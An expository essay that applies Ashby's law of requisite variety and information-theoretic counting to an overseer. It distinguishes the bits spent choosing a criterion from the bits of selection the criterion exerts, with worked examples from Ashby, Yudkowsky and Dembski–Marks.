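# Bits needed to choose a criterion and bits of selection the criterion exerts

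## Regulators, variety and the two counts

The law of requisite variety is one of the best-known results in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It limits how steady a regulator, such as a thermostat or a signalman, can keep things as conditions change. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law in 1956. In the same year he wrote about a different activity, in which one party names a goal and leaves a person or a machine to find something that meets it.

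The first party, the overseer, writes a rule called a criterion. We can measure what the overseer has done by counting the criteria it could have written instead, or by calculating the share of all possible outcomes that pass the criterion it did write. The two numbers can differ greatly, so applying Ashby's law to an overseer requires knowing which one the law concerns.

### Ashby and the water bath

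Ashby (1903–1972) took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine in London and then spent three decades in psychiatric posts, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903–1972*. He began working on cybernetics in his spare time. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*, he started a journal on the organisation of the nervous system in 1928, as a relaxation from everyday work, and kept it for 44 years, filling 25 notebooks. In March 1948 he successfully tested the homeostat, a machine made of four boxes of interacting components, which ran through random settings until four needles came to rest at their central positions. If a bystander scrambled the connections, the machine would start running through settings again. He wrote two books, *Design for a Brain* (1952) and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), and the law appears in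 the second.

A regulator, in Ashby's sense, is whatever responds to disturbances so as to keep some quantity within limits. One of his first examples is a water bath with a thermostat, where the quantity is the water's temperature. The acceptable outcomes, which he labels η, are the temperatures between 36 and 37°C. The disturbances, D, are events that would drive the water out of that range, such as somebody adding cold water, a draught blowing across the surface, or somebody lowering a cold object in. The regulator, R, is the machinery that adjusts the heating in response.

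Ashby imagines a buyer comparing two baths by running them for a day against similar disturbances and looking at the temperature records. The bad bath's temperature varies enough that a reader could work out from the record when the cold and the heat arrived, but the good bath's record is almost flat, so the reader couldn't. He makes the same point about a well-regulated air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn, where the occupant cannot tell what the weather is doing outside. A regulator therefore succeeds to the extent that it keeps differences in the world from producing differences in the outcome.

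None of this explains where η comes from. Ashby assumes throughout the book that outside considerations have already fixed the goal, and he asks only how a regulator can reach it. The goal varies from case to case. A cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet, and an engineer may want a room hot for incubation or cold for refrigeration.

### Variety, bits and the law

Variety is Ashby's word for the number of distinct elements in a set. The series c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve entries but only three different letters, so its variety is three. The count depends partly on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions, has 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36.

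Variety is usually easier to work with in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct elements, because quantities that multiply as plain numbers add as bits. A set of two things has a variety of 1 bit, and each further bit doubles the size of the set. A pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits, since 2 to the power 5.7 is about 52. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. Together they can distinguish sixteen classes, which is 3 bits plus 1 bit, or 4 bits.

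Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only by as much variety as it has in its own responses. The proof assumes that if the regulator always gave the same response, each different disturbance would produce a different outcome. Ashby's example is a press photographer with twenty subjects, all different in exposure and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings to produce uniform negatives. Similarly, if a draught, a spell of sunshine and a cold flask each require a different correction at a water bath, a thermostat with only two corrections cannot bring the bath to the same temperature in all three cases.

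Ashby thought the law hardly worth stating in such easy cases, but expected it to be useful in systems too large for intuition. The statistician Cosma Shalizi takes much the same view in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), calling it "a very simple theorem of information theory" whose consequences he thinks are profound.

### Two ways to measure a criterion

Ashby also uses the word "criterion" in his book, in a passage about a man choosing a car. The man first says the car must cost less than £1000, then that it must take five people, and with each new criterion fewer cars remain. Four definitions make this narrowing exact enough to be counted.

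- The *outcome set* is all the outcomes that could occur, with a weight on each. The weights are equal unless somebody states otherwise.
- A *criterion* is a rule that accepts some outcomes and rejects the rest.
- The *accept set* of a criterion is the set of outcomes that it lets through.
- The *candidate set* is the set of criteria that the overseer could have written, of which the overseer chose one.

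If the candidate set holds M criteria, and the overseer was equally likely to choose any of them, then

choice bits = log₂ M.

If the accept set makes up a fraction *a* of the outcome set, then

selection bits = −log₂ *a*.

Suppose a dealer has 64 models, 16 of which cost less than £1000. A £1000 price limit accepts a quarter of them, and −log₂(1/4) is 2, so the criterion exerts 2 selection bits. If the models have equal weights, subtraction gives the same result, since their variety falls from 6 bits to 4. Ashby measures selection this way, "by the fall in variety". If each car rather than each model counts as an outcome, and the 16 cheap models account for half of the cars on the lot, the same price limit accepts half of the outcome set and exerts 1 bit. The size of the buyer's choice depends instead on which limits he could have named. If he might just as well have named any of eight price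 limits, he made a choice of 3 bits, which is more than his criterion exerts. If £1000 was all he had and no other limit was open to him, he made a choice of 0 bits, and the criterion still exerts 2.

Ashby tells a story about information that parallels that last case. Two enemy countries each capture a soldier, and each soldier's wife receives the message "I am well". The first country lets its prisoners choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". The second permits only "I am well", whatever the prisoner's condition. The first wife therefore learns something about her husband's health, while the second learns only that her husband is alive. Leaving aside the possibility of no message, the first prisoner had log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of choice and the second had none. An overseer whose superiors allow only one wording also has no bits of choice, however strict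 that wording is.

The number of selection bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of options a criterion accepts, so it rises as the criterion becomes stricter. A criterion that accepts one option in two exerts 1 bit of selection, and one that accepts one in 1,024 exerts 10 bits.

| Share rejected | Share accepted | −log₂ of the accepted share (selection bits) | −log₂ of the rejected share |
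|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0014 | 9.97 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 25% | 2 | 0.42 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 19.93 | 0.0000014 |

A criterion that rejects 99.9% of outcomes exerts −log₂(0.001), or 9.97 bits, where 0.001 is the share it accepts. Using the rejected share instead would give −log₂(0.999), or about 0.001 bits, and the result would shrink as the criterion grew stricter. This is because −log₂(0.999) measures how surprising a failure is, and failures are unsurprising when 999 in every thousand outcomes fail.

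The right number, 9.97 bits, also has a practical meaning. Someone who draws at random from the outcome set, putting each failure back, needs a thousand draws on average to get one acceptable outcome, and a thousand is about 2 to the power 9.97. Accepted shares, unlike rejected shares, also multiply when criteria are applied in sequence, so their bits add. If a second criterion accepts one in a thousand of the outcomes that passed the first, one in a million passes both, and the two selections of 9.97 bits total 19.93 bits (the last digit differs because of rounding).

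Selection ranges from 0 bits, for a criterion that accepts everything, to log₂ N bits, for a criterion that accepts exactly one of N equally weighted outcomes. A criterion that accepts nothing cannot be satisfied, and the formula gives no finite number for it.

An ordinary criterion can exert many bits of selection. Ashby's paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, describes a child doodling strings of symbols. The child might write the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³. A criterion that accepts only this string therefore exerts about 73 bits of selection. Ashby estimated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if one reads their turns to left and right as binary digits, produce the same equation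 more than a hundred thousand times a second. It is easy to produce the right answer somewhere among the wrong ones. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the wrong ones, and so becomes "not more but less productive".

### One telephone number

In the same paper, Ashby gives an example that separates the two counts. He wants to telephone a plumber, knows only two, Brown and Green, and decides on Green. Choosing one from two is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Ashby and the secretary have selected the same thing, but her selection is more than fifteen times as large as his when measured in bits.

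In the terms defined above, Ashby is the overseer. His candidate set holds two criteria, "the number listed for Brown" and "the number listed for Green", so his choice is 1 bit. The outcome set is the 50,000 numbers in the directory and the accept set is Green's number alone, so the criterion he hands over exerts 15.6 selection bits. Knowing eight plumbers would have raised his choice to 3 bits without changing the selection. If the directory had listed only 100 numbers, the selection would have dropped to 6.6 bits and his choice would still have been 1 bit.

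The 1 bit covers only the decision between Brown and Green. The man must already have narrowed the field to these two plumbers, but he did that on an earlier occasion and from a set other than the directory. Ashby says that "some amplification" has occurred between the 1 bit and the 15.6. The remainder has to come from somewhere other than the man's decision, and here it comes from a secretary with a directory.

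Ashby's paper is about building machines that could solve problems beyond their designers, and he goes straight from the telephone example to a social one. Suppose we ask such a machine for an organisation of society that will be stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 crimes of violence a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. We make our selection by writing down those conditions, and its size depends on what other conditions we might have named. The machine has to select an organisation from all the ways a society might be arranged, and the size of its selection depends on how many of those there are. Ashby gives no figure for either, and it is hard to see how he could have. But as with the plumber's number, the criterion is chosen from a short list and the solution from an enormous one.

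Ashby's book and paper of 1956 are rather awkward to combine. In the book, somebody fixes the acceptable outcomes before regulation starts, and the law concerns the regulator that must cope with disturbances. In the paper, a human being fixes the acceptable outcomes, designs and builds the machine that is to find one, and then takes no part in the search. An overseer may set a criterion and build nothing. Suppose a supervisor's only act is to hang a card that reads "36 to 37°C" beside the water bath. She picked the card from a box of four, each with a different band on it, and the water, left alone, would be equally likely to end up in any of 32 one-degree bands. Her choice took 2 bits and the criterion exerts 5 bits of selection, but draughts and cold flasks still disturb the bath after she leaves. If an overseer only writes a criterion, which count is the variety that Ashby's law requires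 of a regulator?

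## What each count is measured against

The supervisor's card alone doesn't determine either number. If the box had held eight cards instead of four, picking the same card would have taken 3 bits instead of 2. If the water could have settled in any of 64 bands instead of 32, the same criterion would have exerted 6 bits of selection instead of 5. The number of choice bits depends on the set of possible criteria, and the number of selection bits depends on the weighted set of possible outcomes, so anyone who applies Ashby's law to an overseer must first decide what belongs in each set.

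In the paper reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby compares this dependence to information theory, where the content of a message depends on the population of messages it came from. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he says more bluntly that his measure can't be used to determine how much design a machine contains unless somebody specifies what else the machine might have been. The measure applies "not to the thing that results, but to the act of communication".

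Ashby uses an exercise to catch out readers who forget this. He asks how the variety of a pamphlet that takes ten minutes to read aloud compares with that of a gramophone record of ten minutes' speech. At 120 words a minute and 10 bits a word, ten minutes' speech comes to 12,000 bits. In the next exercise he asks what set the previous one was about. The answer is all the pamphlets in English that take ten minutes to read, and Ashby adds in his printed answer that the variety "belongs not to the pamphlet but to this set".

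### The penny stamp

In another exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp if we regard it as 15,000 half-tone dots, each with any of 10 intensities, and how much if we regard it as the form the Queen selected from three submitted designs. He then asks the reader to explain why the answers disagree.

Picking one of the 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in the dots is a selection of 15,000 × log₂ 10, or about 49,829 bits. Picking one design from three is a selection of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The counts differ because they measure different selections, even though both result in the same stamp.

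Both numbers can describe a single overseer. Suppose the Queen picks one of the three designs and requires every dot to match it. Her choice takes 1.58 bits, and her criterion exerts 49,829 bits of selection among all the possible dot patterns. If she had four designs to choose from, her choice would take 2 bits and the selection would stay the same. If the press could print 20 intensities instead of 10, the selection would rise by one bit per dot, to 64,829 bits, even though the stamp would look the same.

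The larger number also depends on treating all the dot patterns as equally likely. Nearly all of them look like grey fuzz, and no artist would submit them. Weighting each pattern by the chance that an artist would submit it would give a much smaller number.

Ashby gives a more practical case in which a designer has to choose three resistances for an electrical machine. If each can take one of seven standard values between 10 and 100 ohms, the designer must supply 3 × log₂ 7, or 8.4 bits. If each can be any whole number of ohms from 10 to 100, he must supply 3 × log₂ 91, or 19.5 bits, even if he ends up choosing the same three values.

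### Which criteria could the overseer have written?

Ashby says that the size of our choice depends on the other conditions we might have named, but it is unclear which conditions those are. We could count only the criteria that the supervisor considered, all those she had the means to express, or all those she could have understood. These can give very different numbers. The table lists some candidate sets for the supervisor at the water bath, all of which include the card she hung up.

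| What she might have hung beside the bath | Number of candidates | Choice bits |
|---|---|---|
| Either of the two cards she hesitated between | 2 | 1 |
| Any of the four cards in the box | 4 | 2 |
| A card naming any unbroken range of the 32 bands | 528 | 9.04 |
| A card listing any of the 32 bands, in any combination, with at least one on it | 2³² − 1 | 32.0 |
| Any text of 20 signs, blanks included, from a stock of 50 signs | 50²⁰ | 112.9 |

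The criterion exerts 5 bits of selection in every row. Ashby's 1-bit choice between plumbers belongs with the top row because he counted only the two he was deciding between.

The table has no row for the criteria the supervisor could understand, because it isn't clear how to count them. She would understand any of the 528 ranges. A typical list from the fourth row has about 16 bands scattered along the scale, and she could read it aloud without knowing why anyone would want the water there. Most texts in the bottom row are gibberish. The set she could understand is presumably larger than the box and smaller than the bottom row, but those two bounds are more than 100 bits apart.

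A long or complicated criterion can take only 1 bit to choose. Ashby makes this point about courtship signals. When the possible messages are "courting" and "not-courting", the signal carries 1 bit, and he says the complexities of the molecule and the ritual that convey it are irrelevant. Likewise, an overseer who adopts a forty-page specification over the only alternative makes a 1-bit choice.

**Texts with the same accept set.** "36 to 37°C" and "96.8 to 98.6°F" accept exactly the same water. A supervisor choosing between them faces a choice of 1 bit among texts and 0 bits among rules. Since a criterion here means a rule, it makes sense to count the pair once, unless the question is about wording. The number of texts can be much larger than the number of rules. There are only 2³² ways to divide 32 bands into accepted and rejected, so the 50²⁰ texts in the bottom row can express at most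 32 bits' worth of different rules about them.

Ashby also has an exercise of this kind. Three resistances, each of 10, 20 or 30 ohms, are connected in parallel, and he asks how much variety the designer must supply to reduce the possible electrical properties to one. The variety among those properties is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because swapping two resistors in parallel doesn't change the total resistance, and only 10 different totals are possible. Counting all 27 ways to assign the values would give 4.75 bits.

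**Different criteria that would serve equally well.** Even when two criteria let through different outcomes, the overseer may have no reason to prefer one to the other. If G of the M candidates would serve her purpose equally well, the choice she needs to make is

log₂(M/G) bits.

If two of the four cards would keep the samples in the bath equally healthy, she needs only log₂(4/2), or 1 bit, to put a suitable card on the wall, although specifying a particular card still takes 2 bits. If all four would work equally well, she needs 0 bits and can pick one at random.

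The resistors show how much the number of bits needed depends on the purpose. A designer who wants the resistance that 10, 20 and 30 ohms give together can assign the three values in any of six ways, so he needs log₂(27/6), or 2.17 bits. If he wants the lowest resistance available, only 10, 10 and 10 will do, so he needs the full log₂(27), or 4.75 bits. Since log₂(M/G) equals −log₂(G/M), this is the formula for selection bits applied to criteria instead of outcomes, with "would serve the purpose" as the criterion.

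**Unequal probabilities.** The formula log₂ M assumes that the overseer was equally likely to choose any candidate. If she wasn't, the count is instead −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the criterion she chose. Suppose she hangs up one of the four cards, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Choosing the most likely card then counts as 1 bit, the next as 2 bits, and either of the last two as 3 bits. The average is 1.75 bits, less than the 2 bits for four equally likely cards.

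Code length is a common way to assign these probabilities when nobody has recorded how often the overseer chooses each criterion. The four cards could have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits long. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a listener always knows when one has ended. A criterion whose codeword has L digits is treated as having probability 2⁻ᴸ, so its choice bits equal L. The number of choice bits therefore depends on the code. A laboratory that normally keeps its baths at 36 to 37°C might give that card a one-digit codeword, while one that rarely does might use three digits.

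### Designing by telephone

Ashby suggests imagining that the designer has to do the whole job by telephone, or through some other specific channel. The quantity of design is then the amount of information the designer has to send, which determines the capacity the channel needs.

Suppose the supervisor phones an assistant who has the open box of four cards. She can say "the third one", which takes 2 bits. If he has only a blank card but knows that she will want some unbroken range of the 32 bands, she has to convey one of 528 possibilities. Ten yes-or-no questions would always be enough to identify it, but nine might not, since nine answers distinguish only 512 possibilities. If he knows nothing about what she might want, she has to dictate the text sign by sign. Similarly, if the Queen calls a printer who has the three designs, she needs 1.58 bits to pick one. If he has only a blank plate,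 she has to read out 15,000 intensities.

Ashby says later in the book that this device will resolve any dispute about the measurement. That seems a little optimistic, because it moves the question to the listener. The candidate set becomes whatever the assistant thought, before the telephone rang, that the supervisor might say. We can ask him about that or look at what is in front of him, which is easier than reconstructing what she was considering. But their lists can differ. If she was hesitating between two cards and he had four, the call takes 2 bits, while her choice takes only 1. The answerer's list is the one to use when measuring how much an overseer tells an answerer.

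### Weights on the outcomes

The number of selection bits also depends on the weight given to each outcome, so two people can agree on the criterion, the outcomes and which outcomes pass, and still disagree about the number of bits.

If one in 2⁵⁰⁰ random strings of some fixed length proves a theorem, the criterion "is a valid proof of this theorem" exerts 500 bits of selection on them. If the strings come instead from a good mathematician, 90% of whose drafts are valid, the same criterion exerts only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The set of possible strings can be the same in both cases. The count differs because the mathematician produces valid proofs far more often than a random source does.

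Similarly, selecting the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 from the child's doodles in symbols took about 73 bits when all strings of its length were equally likely. If the child learns enough trigonometry to write that identity once in every eight attempts, a criterion that accepts nothing else exerts 3 bits of selection on the child's output. The child now does the other roughly 70 bits of selection before the criterion is applied.

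Both weightings are valid, but they measure different things. Weighting all strings equally measures how rare proofs are among strings. Weighting strings by how often a particular answerer produces them measures how much of that answerer's output a checker will reject, and therefore how many attempts we should expect to need before one passes. The first draft will usually pass at 0.15 bits, but at 500 bits there is no point in waiting for one that does. It would therefore be a serious mistake to quote 500 bits as a measure of what the checker did to the mathematician's drafts.

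### Selection in stages

An overseer often applies several criteria in turn, like Ashby's man choosing a car. Ashby's rule is that, measured in bits, the overall selection can't exceed the sum of the separate selections.

Ashby illustrates the limit with a pack of 52 cards, which has a variety of 5.7 bits. A 2-bit selection, such as naming a suit, leaves 13 cards. A further 3-bit selection can distinguish only eight groups, so at least one group must hold two or more of the 13 cards. Selecting a single card takes at least another 0.7 bits, since 2 + 3 + 0.7 = 5.7. Ashby says the limit is absolute and doesn't depend on the method of selection.

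Ashby's exercises apply the same counting to machines. A machine with three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, moves from each state to one of the three, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such machines. A state of equilibrium is one that the machine stays in once it gets there. Ashby adds the restriction "It must have no state of equilibrium" and asks how much selection this exerts.

We can apply the restriction one state at a time. Forbidding *a* to lead to itself leaves two of its three possibilities, a selection of log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits. Doing the same for *b* and *c* adds 0.585 bits each. This leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 27 machines, for a total of log₂(27/8), or 1.75 bits. The opposite restriction, that all three states must be states of equilibrium, leaves one of the 27 machines and exerts 4.75 bits of selection.

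Ashby then applies the first restriction to bigger machines. With *n* states there are *n*ⁿ machines, of which (*n* − 1)ⁿ have no state of equilibrium. The selection is 1.52 bits for ten states and 1.45 bits for a hundred, and Ashby gives its limit as 1.4 bits. The number of machines grows from 27 for three states to 10²⁰⁰ for a hundred, so a huge outcome set doesn't by itself make a criterion selective. By contrast, the restriction that every state must be a state of equilibrium exerts 33 bits of selection for ten states and 664 for a hundred.

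The three stages in the first exercise were easy to add because forbidding *a* to lead to itself doesn't affect where *b* or *c* leads. Criteria often depend on each other, however. In Ashby's example, British traffic lights have three lamps, which could show eight combinations if each lit independently. Only four occur: red alone, red with yellow, green alone, and yellow alone. If these four have equal weights, "red lit" accepts two of them and exerts 1 bit, while "green unlit" accepts three and exerts 0.42 bits. The table shows the result of applying criteria in pairs.

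| Pair of criteria | Bits of each one alone | Sum | Bits of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lit, green unlit | 1 and 0.42 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Red lit, yellow lit | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red unlit, green unlit | 1 and 0.42 | 1.42 | 2 |

Green is never lit when red is, so adding "green unlit" to "red lit" removes no further combinations. Adding it to "red unlit" leaves only yellow alone, and the two criteria together exert more selection than the sum of what each exerts alone. Ashby's rule still holds if we measure each stage against the survivors of the stage before. "Red unlit" leaves two combinations and "green unlit" then removes one of them, so it exerts 1 bit at that stage rather than the 0.42 bits it exerts alone.

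If all eight combinations were possible and equally likely, the lamps would vary independently and every pair in the table would exert exactly 2 bits. Whether two criteria overlap is therefore another thing we have to learn from the outcomes, not the criteria. If an overseer tests each requirement in a long list separately and adds up the bits, the total may be far too high or far too low.

### Ranked outcomes

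So far an outcome has either passed or failed, but people can often say which of two outcomes is better without having a pass mark in mind. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a count in bits for this case.

His measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes, and a measure on the space of outcomes, which for a finite set can be a plain count. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. With eight outcomes, the best scores log₂(8/1), or 3 bits, the second best scores 2 bits, the fourth best scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0.

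In this report's terms, these are the selection bits of the criterion "at least as good as what we got". The result sets the pass mark, so the overseer doesn't write this criterion in advance. A random draw from the eight outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average, so a score of about one bit is poor evidence that anyone was trying to get a good outcome.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates Yudkowsky's count with a default probability distribution in place of equal weights. The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a probability of 1/4 under the default.

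The count ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using numerical utilities measured up from the worst outcome. But adding a bad enough outcome with zero probability can then make the score arbitrarily low. It wouldn't change the selection bits, because an outcome with zero probability doesn't affect the accepted share.

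Several people have objected that the count depends too much on its reference set. *How to measure optimisation power* cites a wiki's example of a one-in-a-million solution, worth 19.9 bits because "it would take a million random tries" to do as well, and asks what a million random tries would be. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the number seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space and left out how many trials the optimiser had used. A commenter on the 2023 post imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The commenter added that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem, basically".

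These objections are fair if the number is meant to measure effort or skill. They are weaker if it is meant only to measure how small a target somebody hit, relative to stated weights. Yudkowsky accepts that the weights matter. He says people tend not to be impressed by an "obvious" solution because a human mind finds it so easily that it seems probable, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. He also notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did the work of creating the program once, while the program has to find good moves afresh in every game.

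Yudkowsky also considers how many bits it takes to state the preferences. Suppose 30 flips of a coin give a random-looking sequence. We could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and got it, which would be 30 bits of selection. Yudkowsky's test is whether telling somebody what the mind wants, and how powerful it is, shortens the whole description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because specifying one sequence out of 2³⁰ takes 30 bits, as many as the supposed selection. The criterion "heads and tails alternate, starting with heads" also accepts only one sequence and exerts 30 bits, but an overseer could pick it from a list of eight simple patterns using 3 bits.

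## When strong selection requires a choice among many criteria

An overseer can sometimes get many bits of selection from a criterion that takes few bits to choose, as with the alternating coin flips. The two counts can differ widely, as a few small cases show.

### Three small cases

Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) equally weighted outcomes, and an overseer must choose between two criteria, each of which accepts a different single outcome. Her choice takes 1 bit, and either criterion exerts 40 bits of selection.

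Choosing a criterion can also take more bits than the criterion exerts. Suppose there are 16 equally weighted outcomes, and the candidate set contains every criterion that accepts exactly eight of them. There are 12,870 such criteria, so choosing one takes log₂ 12,870, or about 13.65 bits. Each criterion accepts half of the outcomes, so it exerts only 1 bit of selection.

The two counts are equal if the candidate set consists of all the criteria that accept exactly one outcome. With N outcomes there are N such criteria, and each accepts 1/N of the outcomes, so both counts are log₂ N bits.

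| Candidate set | Choice bits | Selection bits | Share of outcomes that at least one candidate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, each accepting a different one of 2⁴⁰ outcomes | 1 | 40 | 2⁻³⁹ |
| Every criterion that accepts eight of 16 outcomes | 13.65 | 1 | 100% |
| Every criterion that accepts one of 16 outcomes | 4 | 4 | 100% |

In general, neither count limits the other. But as the last column shows, the overseer with two criteria can ask for only two of the trillion outcomes. That is fine if she will always want one of those two, but neither criterion helps if she wants anything else.

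### The covering inequality

Suppose the overseer will need one particular outcome, the target, and every outcome is equally likely to be the target. Once she learns the target, she searches her candidate set for a criterion that accepts it. The candidate set *serves* a target if at least one candidate accepts it. If every candidate must exert at least *s* bits of selection, how many candidates does she need to serve a fraction *c* of the targets?

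A criterion that exerts at least *s* bits accepts at most 2⁻ˢ of the outcomes. M such criteria together accept at most M × 2⁻ˢ of them, and they only reach that total if no two accept sets overlap. To serve a fraction *c* of the targets, she therefore needs

M × 2⁻ˢ ≥ *c*,

or, in bits,

log₂ M ≥ *s* + log₂ *c*.

Since *c* is at most 1, log₂ *c* is zero or negative. It is the discount she gets for leaving some targets unserved.

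Suppose every criterion must exert 20 bits of selection and the overseer wants to serve half of the targets. She needs at least 20 + log₂(1/2) = 19 bits of choice, or 524,288 criteria. Serving every target would take 20 bits and serving a tenth of them would take 16.7, so giving up nine targets in ten reduces the choice she needs by only 3.3 bits. If she has just 1,024 criteria, or 10 bits of choice, she can serve at most one target in 1,024.

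The inequality gives a minimum, and a candidate set can be much larger than it needs to be. With 16 outcomes and 1 bit of selection, two criteria that accept opposite halves of the outcomes are enough to serve every target. Including the other 12,868 half-size criteria adds 12.65 bits of choice but serves no new targets. Any given outcome passes 6,435 of the 12,870 criteria, so if all of those would suit the overseer equally well, the choice she needs to make, log₂(M/G), is 1 bit.

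Ashby's telephone call satisfies the inequality, even though he made a choice of only 1 bit and his criterion exerted 15.6 bits of selection on the directory. One bit was enough because his two criteria pick out only two of the 50,000 numbers, and he was never going to want any of the others. Log₂(2/50,000) is −14.6, so the inequality requires a choice of 15.6 − 14.6 = 1 bit, which is exactly the choice he made.

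It would be more natural to say that Ashby's criteria served every target he might have had. To do this, we can measure each accept set by the probability that it contains the target instead of by its share of the directory. If this probability is at most 2⁻ᵗ for every criterion, the same argument gives log₂ M ≥ *t* + log₂ *c*. If Ashby was equally likely to want Brown's number or Green's, the accept set of "the number listed for Green" contains the target with probability 1/2, so *t* and *c* are both 1. Strong selection among outcomes therefore requires a choice among many criteria only to the extent that it also selects strongly among the things the overseer might need.

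### Criteria that divide the outcomes between them

The candidate criteria *partition* the outcomes if every outcome passes exactly one of them, as the four suits partition a pack of cards.

If M criteria partition the outcomes into equal parts, each accepts 1/M of them, so choosing a criterion takes log₂ M bits and the criterion exerts log₂ M bits of selection. Naming one of the four suits takes 2 bits and exerts 2 bits of selection. At the water bath, both quantities are 3 bits with eight cards that each name a different run of four bands, and 5 bits with 32 cards that each name a different single band.

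The parts can also be unequal. Suppose four cards divide the 32 bands into groups of 16, 8, 4 and 4. The cards exert 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of selection. If the supervisor is equally likely to pick any card, her choice is always 2 bits, which is more than the broadest card exerts and less than each of the two narrowest exerts.

Suppose instead that each sample is equally likely to need any of the 32 bands, and she always hangs up the card that includes the right one. She uses the four cards with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so choosing them takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, the same as the selection each card exerts. Both average 1.75 bits.

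People who assume that a criterion can't exert more selection than its author put into choosing it may be thinking of a case like this. It requires that the criteria don't overlap and that targets are as likely as random outcomes to fall in each accept set.

### The cost of finding a good search

The mathematician William Dembski and the electrical engineer Robert Marks have argued for a stronger claim, that finding a good way to search always takes at least as much information as it saves. In *The Conservation of Information*, Dembski (2006) argued that good searches "do not magically materialize" and that finding them requires another search.

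Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, compared two kinds of search. A blind search draws an outcome with all outcomes equally likely, and hits the target with probability *p*. An assisted search draws from a different probability distribution, and hits the target with probability *q*. Dembski and Marks call −log₂ *p* the endogenous information of the problem. It equals the selection bits of a criterion that accepts only the target, with equal weights on the outcomes. They call log₂(*q*/*p*) the active information, which is the number of bits the assistance saves.

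In one example, the target is the bottom right square of a four-by-four grid. A blind search finds it with probability 1/16, so the problem has 4 bits of endogenous information. Search A covers only the rightmost column and finds the target with probability 1/4, which saves 2 bits. Search B covers only the bottom three rows and finds it with probability 1/12, which saves 0.42 bits. Choosing between A and B by coin toss gives the average of the two probabilities, 1/6, and saves 1.41 bits.

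How good a search is depends on the target. If the target is in the bottom left square instead, search A can never find it. The coin toss succeeds with probability 1/24, which is worse than blind search, and the active information is −0.59 bits.

**Markov's inequality** limits how common good searches can be. Suppose the average chance of success across some set of candidate searches is *p*, and a fraction *f* of them succeed with probability at least *q*. Those searches alone contribute at least *f* × *q* to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So *f* × *q* is at most *p*, and

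*f* ≤ *p*/*q*.

For the same reason, if the people in a village own one cow each on average, no more than a tenth of them can own ten or more.

Picking one of the good searches out of the candidate set therefore takes at least log₂(*q*/*p*) bits, which is the number of bits a search with success probability *q* saves. If *p* is 2⁻²⁰ and *q* is 1/2, the search saves 19 bits and picking it takes at least 19. This is the same 19 bits as in the covering example, where an overseer wanted 20-bit criteria for half of the targets.

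However, *p* has stood for two different things. In the formula for the saving, it is the probability that a blind search succeeds. In Markov's inequality, it is the average probability of success over the candidate searches. If these two numbers are equal, it follows that choosing a good search takes at least as many bits as the search saves.

### Averaging over searches

Dembski and Marks make the two numbers equal by considering every possible search. They define an assisted search as a probability distribution over the outcomes, and they treat all such distributions as equally likely. They prove that the average of these distributions is the uniform one, which is blind search. In the grid, for example, no square is special in the set of all distributions, so each square has an average probability of 1/16.

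They also derive a much higher cost than Markov's inequality gives. With K outcomes and a single target, the fraction of distributions that give the target a probability of at least *q* is

(1 − *q*)ᴷ⁻¹.

For the grid and a success probability of 1/2, this is (1/2)¹⁵, or one in 32,768. Finding such a search takes 15 bits, but using it saves only 3. With 1,024 outcomes, finding one would take 1,023 bits and using it would save 9. Dembski and Marks conclude that the difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially with the number of bits it saves.

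This requirement is exponential because of which candidates we chose to consider. Most probability distributions over many outcomes are spread out, so very few put half their probability on one particular square. If we consider only the 16 searches that each look in a single square, one of them always succeeds, and finding it takes 4 bits, the same number it saves.

Dembski and Marks also remark that if we know nothing about the target, any non-uniform search will on average perform worse than a random one. The blog post *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) disputes this and points out that earlier theorems of this kind would lead one to expect equal performance.

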